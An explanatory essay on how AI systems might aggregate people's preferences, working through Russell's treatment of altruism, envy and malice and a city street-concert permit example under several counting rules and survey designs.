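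This reply doesn't follow from the model. Robbie gives resources to Alice until a tiny transfer in either direction would leave the total unchanged. At that point, a tiny transfer back to Bob would make selfish Alice worse off, so it must make Bob better off by the same amount. Robbie therefore always gives Alice more than Bob would choose to give her. Suppose they have £100 between them, and each person's wellbeing is the logarithm of their money. Robbie would give Alice £60 and Bob £40, but Bob would choose to keep £67. Even if Bob gave his daughter's wellbeing five times the weight of his own, he would keep about £17, and Robbie would leave him £14.

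If C is negative, one person gains from the other's misfortune itself, which Russell calls negative altruism. He distinguishes this from ordinary greed, where Alice takes from Bob only because she wants more for herself. He cites Harsanyi's 1977 argument for ignoring malice and says designers could reasonably put a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" here. Harsanyi later suggested ignoring kind preferences too, but Russell doesn't.

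Russell thinks negative altruism comes less often from sadism than from envy and pride, which are harder to filter out. Let E be how much Alice minds each unit by which Bob is ahead of her, and P how much she enjoys each unit by which she is ahead of him. Her utility is then

U(Alice) = (1 + E + P) × w(Alice) + (C − E − P) × w(Bob).

Suppose there are two versions of Alice, neither of whom feels pride. The first cares about Bob's wellbeing (C = 0.5) but also envies him (E = 0.2), so her overall weights are 1.2 for her own wellbeing and 0.3 for his. The second cares less about Bob (C = 0.25) and has no envy, so her weights are 1 and 0.25. Both ratios are four to one, so the two Alices will always make the same choices between their own wellbeing and Bob's. A robot designed to ignore envy should give Bob's wellbeing a weight of 0.5 for the first Alice and 0.25 for the second, but it couldn't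 tell them apart by watching those choices.

Russell notes that people usually envy things they can see, such as status and possessions. If Alice is happy for Bob to get a better mattress but not a better car, she may therefore be envious as well as fond of him. But Russell also warns that pride and envy may be important to people's self-esteem, so designers should think carefully about the effects of ignoring them. His later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* still lists the preferences of "evil individuals" among open research problems.

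A filter would also affect animals. Russell's machines would protect them only as far as people care about them. He rejects giving every animal equal weight, because Antarctic krill alone outnumber people by fifty thousand to one. If designers left out people's concern for others, including animals, his machines would give no weight to an animal that nobody used or enjoyed. Designers who count only private effects therefore need to decide separately how much animals' own welfare matters.

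Russell also doubts that people would buy a perfectly impartial robot. He imagines its owner, Harriet, coming home hungry and learning that it is leaving for Somalia, where people need it more. But robots that serve only their owners would favour people who care less about others. In an example from Rohin Shah's *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible*, Harriet is running late for a meeting with Ivan. If she doesn't care about him, her assistant might arrange for him to be even later. Shah thinks that if everyone had such an assistant, people might still limit this behaviour by penalising each other for it, as they do now.

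Considerate people could lose out even if nobody cheated. Suppose Harriet cares about Ivan as much as about herself, while he is selfish, and their AI assistants negotiate over how to divide 100 units of wellbeing. Her full preferences rank every division equally, so an assistant that acts on them has no reason to object when Ivan's assistant asks for everything. Harriet's assistant would serve her better if it bargained for her private interests and let her decide what to give away.

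### One street concert under three rules

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide on permits for street events. X wants to give a concert and values it at 4. A neighbour values it at −1 because of the noise. Someone in a distant part of the city disapproves of street concerts and values this one at −6. A friend who won't be there is pleased for X and values it at 2.

| | Count everything | Count private effects only | Drop disapproval, keep kindness |
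|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neighbour | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Distant disapprover | −6 | left out | left out |
| Friend | 2 | 2 left out | 2 |
| Total | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Total if the city pays 2 | −3: refuse | 1: allow | 3: allow |
| Total if the city pays 4 | −5: refuse | −1: refuse | 1: allow |

At a cost of 2, the system allows the concert unless it counts the disapproval. At a cost of 4, it allows the concert only if it counts the friend's pleasure but not the disapproval.

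The last column assumes that the friend doesn't mind who pays, which is reasonable if the money comes from taxpayers the friend has never met. But if the city charges X the full 4, X gains nothing from the concert, and the friend has nothing to be pleased about. Only the neighbour's loss remains, so the total is −1 and the system should refuse. Adding the friend's 2 and then subtracting the fee would repeat the mistake about Alice and Bob's apartment.

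Russell's proposal would help X only if the distant person's preference were negative altruism, such as resentment of X's success, which Robbie could ignore. But the person may wish X no harm and simply believe that streets should be quiet. Russell would give some weight to people's unhappiness when others break a rule they believe in. If that unhappiness accounts for the whole −6, Robbie would refuse the permit even if the concert cost the city nothing.

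A system trained on pooled choices would behave differently again. In the model that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, someone who values one option u more than the alternative chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). X would therefore choose the concert 98 per cent of the time, while the friend would choose it 88 per cent of the time, the neighbour 27 per cent and the disapprover 0.2 per cent. The average is 53 per cent, so the system would allow slightly more than half of such concerts, although the four people's values add up to −1.

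Pooling limits the effect of strong feelings, because nobody can do more than say no every time. Halving the strength of the disapproval would raise the figure by one percentage point, to 54 per cent. But adding more people who disapprove can still have a large effect. If another ten distant people each gave the concert a value of −1, the system would allow only 34 per cent of such concerts.

### Four designs

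The designers of an AI system could count every preference, count only effects on each person's own life, exclude preferences with bad motives, or ask people separately about their own lives and about policy.

| Design | Data it needs | How people could game it | Who sets the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | One overall answer from each person | Exaggerate, or recruit distant supporters | Nobody filters motives, but designers choose whom to ask |
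| Count private effects | The effect on each person's own life | Describe disapproval as a personal cost | Whoever defines a personal effect |
| Filter by motive | Answers, plus evidence of the reasons behind them | Give an acceptable reason | Whoever lists the unacceptable motives |
| Ask two questions | Separate answers about personal effects and policy | Exaggerate the personal effects | Whoever writes the questions and decides how to use the policy answers |

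Designers must make moral judgements even if their AI system counts every preference. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, explains that they must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to society's combined values, because the values can't be combined until the decisions have been made. If the city consults only people within earshot of the concert, it leaves out both the disapprover and the friend without asking about anyone's motives.

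Counting everything also rewards exaggeration. If the friend claimed a value of 5 instead of 2, the total would rise from −1 to 2. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe voting rules that record only which option each person prefers, so nobody can gain by lying. Under such rules, X and the friend would tie with the neighbour and the disapprover. Removing the incentive to lie doesn't protect X from the disapprover, who doesn't need to lie.

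Ignoring how strongly people feel can also do great harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a system that follows a randomly chosen person's preferences can lose almost all the achievable welfare when most people mildly oppose something that a few want very much. The losses were limited in the four datasets they studied, where preferences didn't follow this pattern.

Counting private effects protects X from distant disapproval as long as people report those effects honestly. The city can check whether someone who complains about noise lives nearby, but it is harder to check how much the noise bothers them. A neighbour who claims a loss of 5 instead of 1 could turn the total from 3 to −1.

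One remedy is to learn from choices that people have to live with. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) studies a robot that first watches people choose for themselves and then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. Someone who wants to mislead the robot has to choose options they like less, which reduces the temptation. For example, a neighbour who had turned down a cheap flat on a quieter street would find it hard to claim that noise was unbearable. Such choices are better evidence of private effects than of disapproval, because people can disapprove of a distant concert without giving anything up.

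A filter on motives needs the most information and is the easiest to abuse. The disapprover could claim to be worried about litter. An AI system with access to people's messages might detect the real reason, but few people would want a city to read their messages before deciding whether their objections count. Officials who wanted the concert could also dismiss honest complaints as spite. The filter is more reasonable when the hostility is open, as when someone writes that they object because of X's religion.

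Designers could avoid guessing at raters' motives by asking them whether they would find an answer useful if they had made the request, and whether the chatbot should give it to other people who ask. Gina would say yes to both and Martha no to both, while Leo would say no to the first and yes to the second. The designers would then know that Martha's objection was about other people.

Most of the methods that Halpern and colleagues survey use only people's choices between pairs of answers, so they can't make this distinction. Wojtowicz and colleagues' four tests also used overall choices. Flanigan and colleagues separate the two in their model of public-spirited voters, but their voting rules use only the final rankings. They also assume that voters care about everyone equally, which isn't true of Martha or X's friend.

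Asking twice as many questions may not produce twice as much information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no real preference, and that checking whether a person answers consistently can help identify the answers that do. A company could repeat some questions in different words and give less weight to answers that change. Baum also warns about loaded questions. Many people who would let a chatbot explain the odds at roulette would say no if the company asked whether the chatbot should "encourage gambling".

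Designers would still have to decide how to use the answers about policy. If they add these answers to the personal effects, they will be counting everything again. If they let a majority forbid any answer it dislikes, Martha's side could have even more power than before. It seems better to use the policy answers only for general rules that people can debate, such as a minimum age for gambling advice or a limit on noise after ten at night, and to judge individual cases by their effects on the people involved.

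In the concert case, the system would then ask everyone how the event would affect their own lives. The friend could report any pleasure they would actually feel, and the distant person any distress. The designers might still refuse to count distress that came from contempt for X. The system would give no separate weight to anyone's wish that X should or shouldn't perform. Its recommendation would fall between the private total and the other two, depending on how much of each person's preference consists of pleasure or distress they would feel.

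Whoever chooses the questions and the weights will have a lot of power. Wojtowicz and colleagues accept that this is true of their own methods, but point out that ordinary training already gives companies the same power, because they decide whose ratings to collect. An explicit filter at least lets people see what the designers left out. If the city publishes its rule, the distant disapprover can find out why their objection didn't count against X, and can campaign for a noise limit that applies to everyone.
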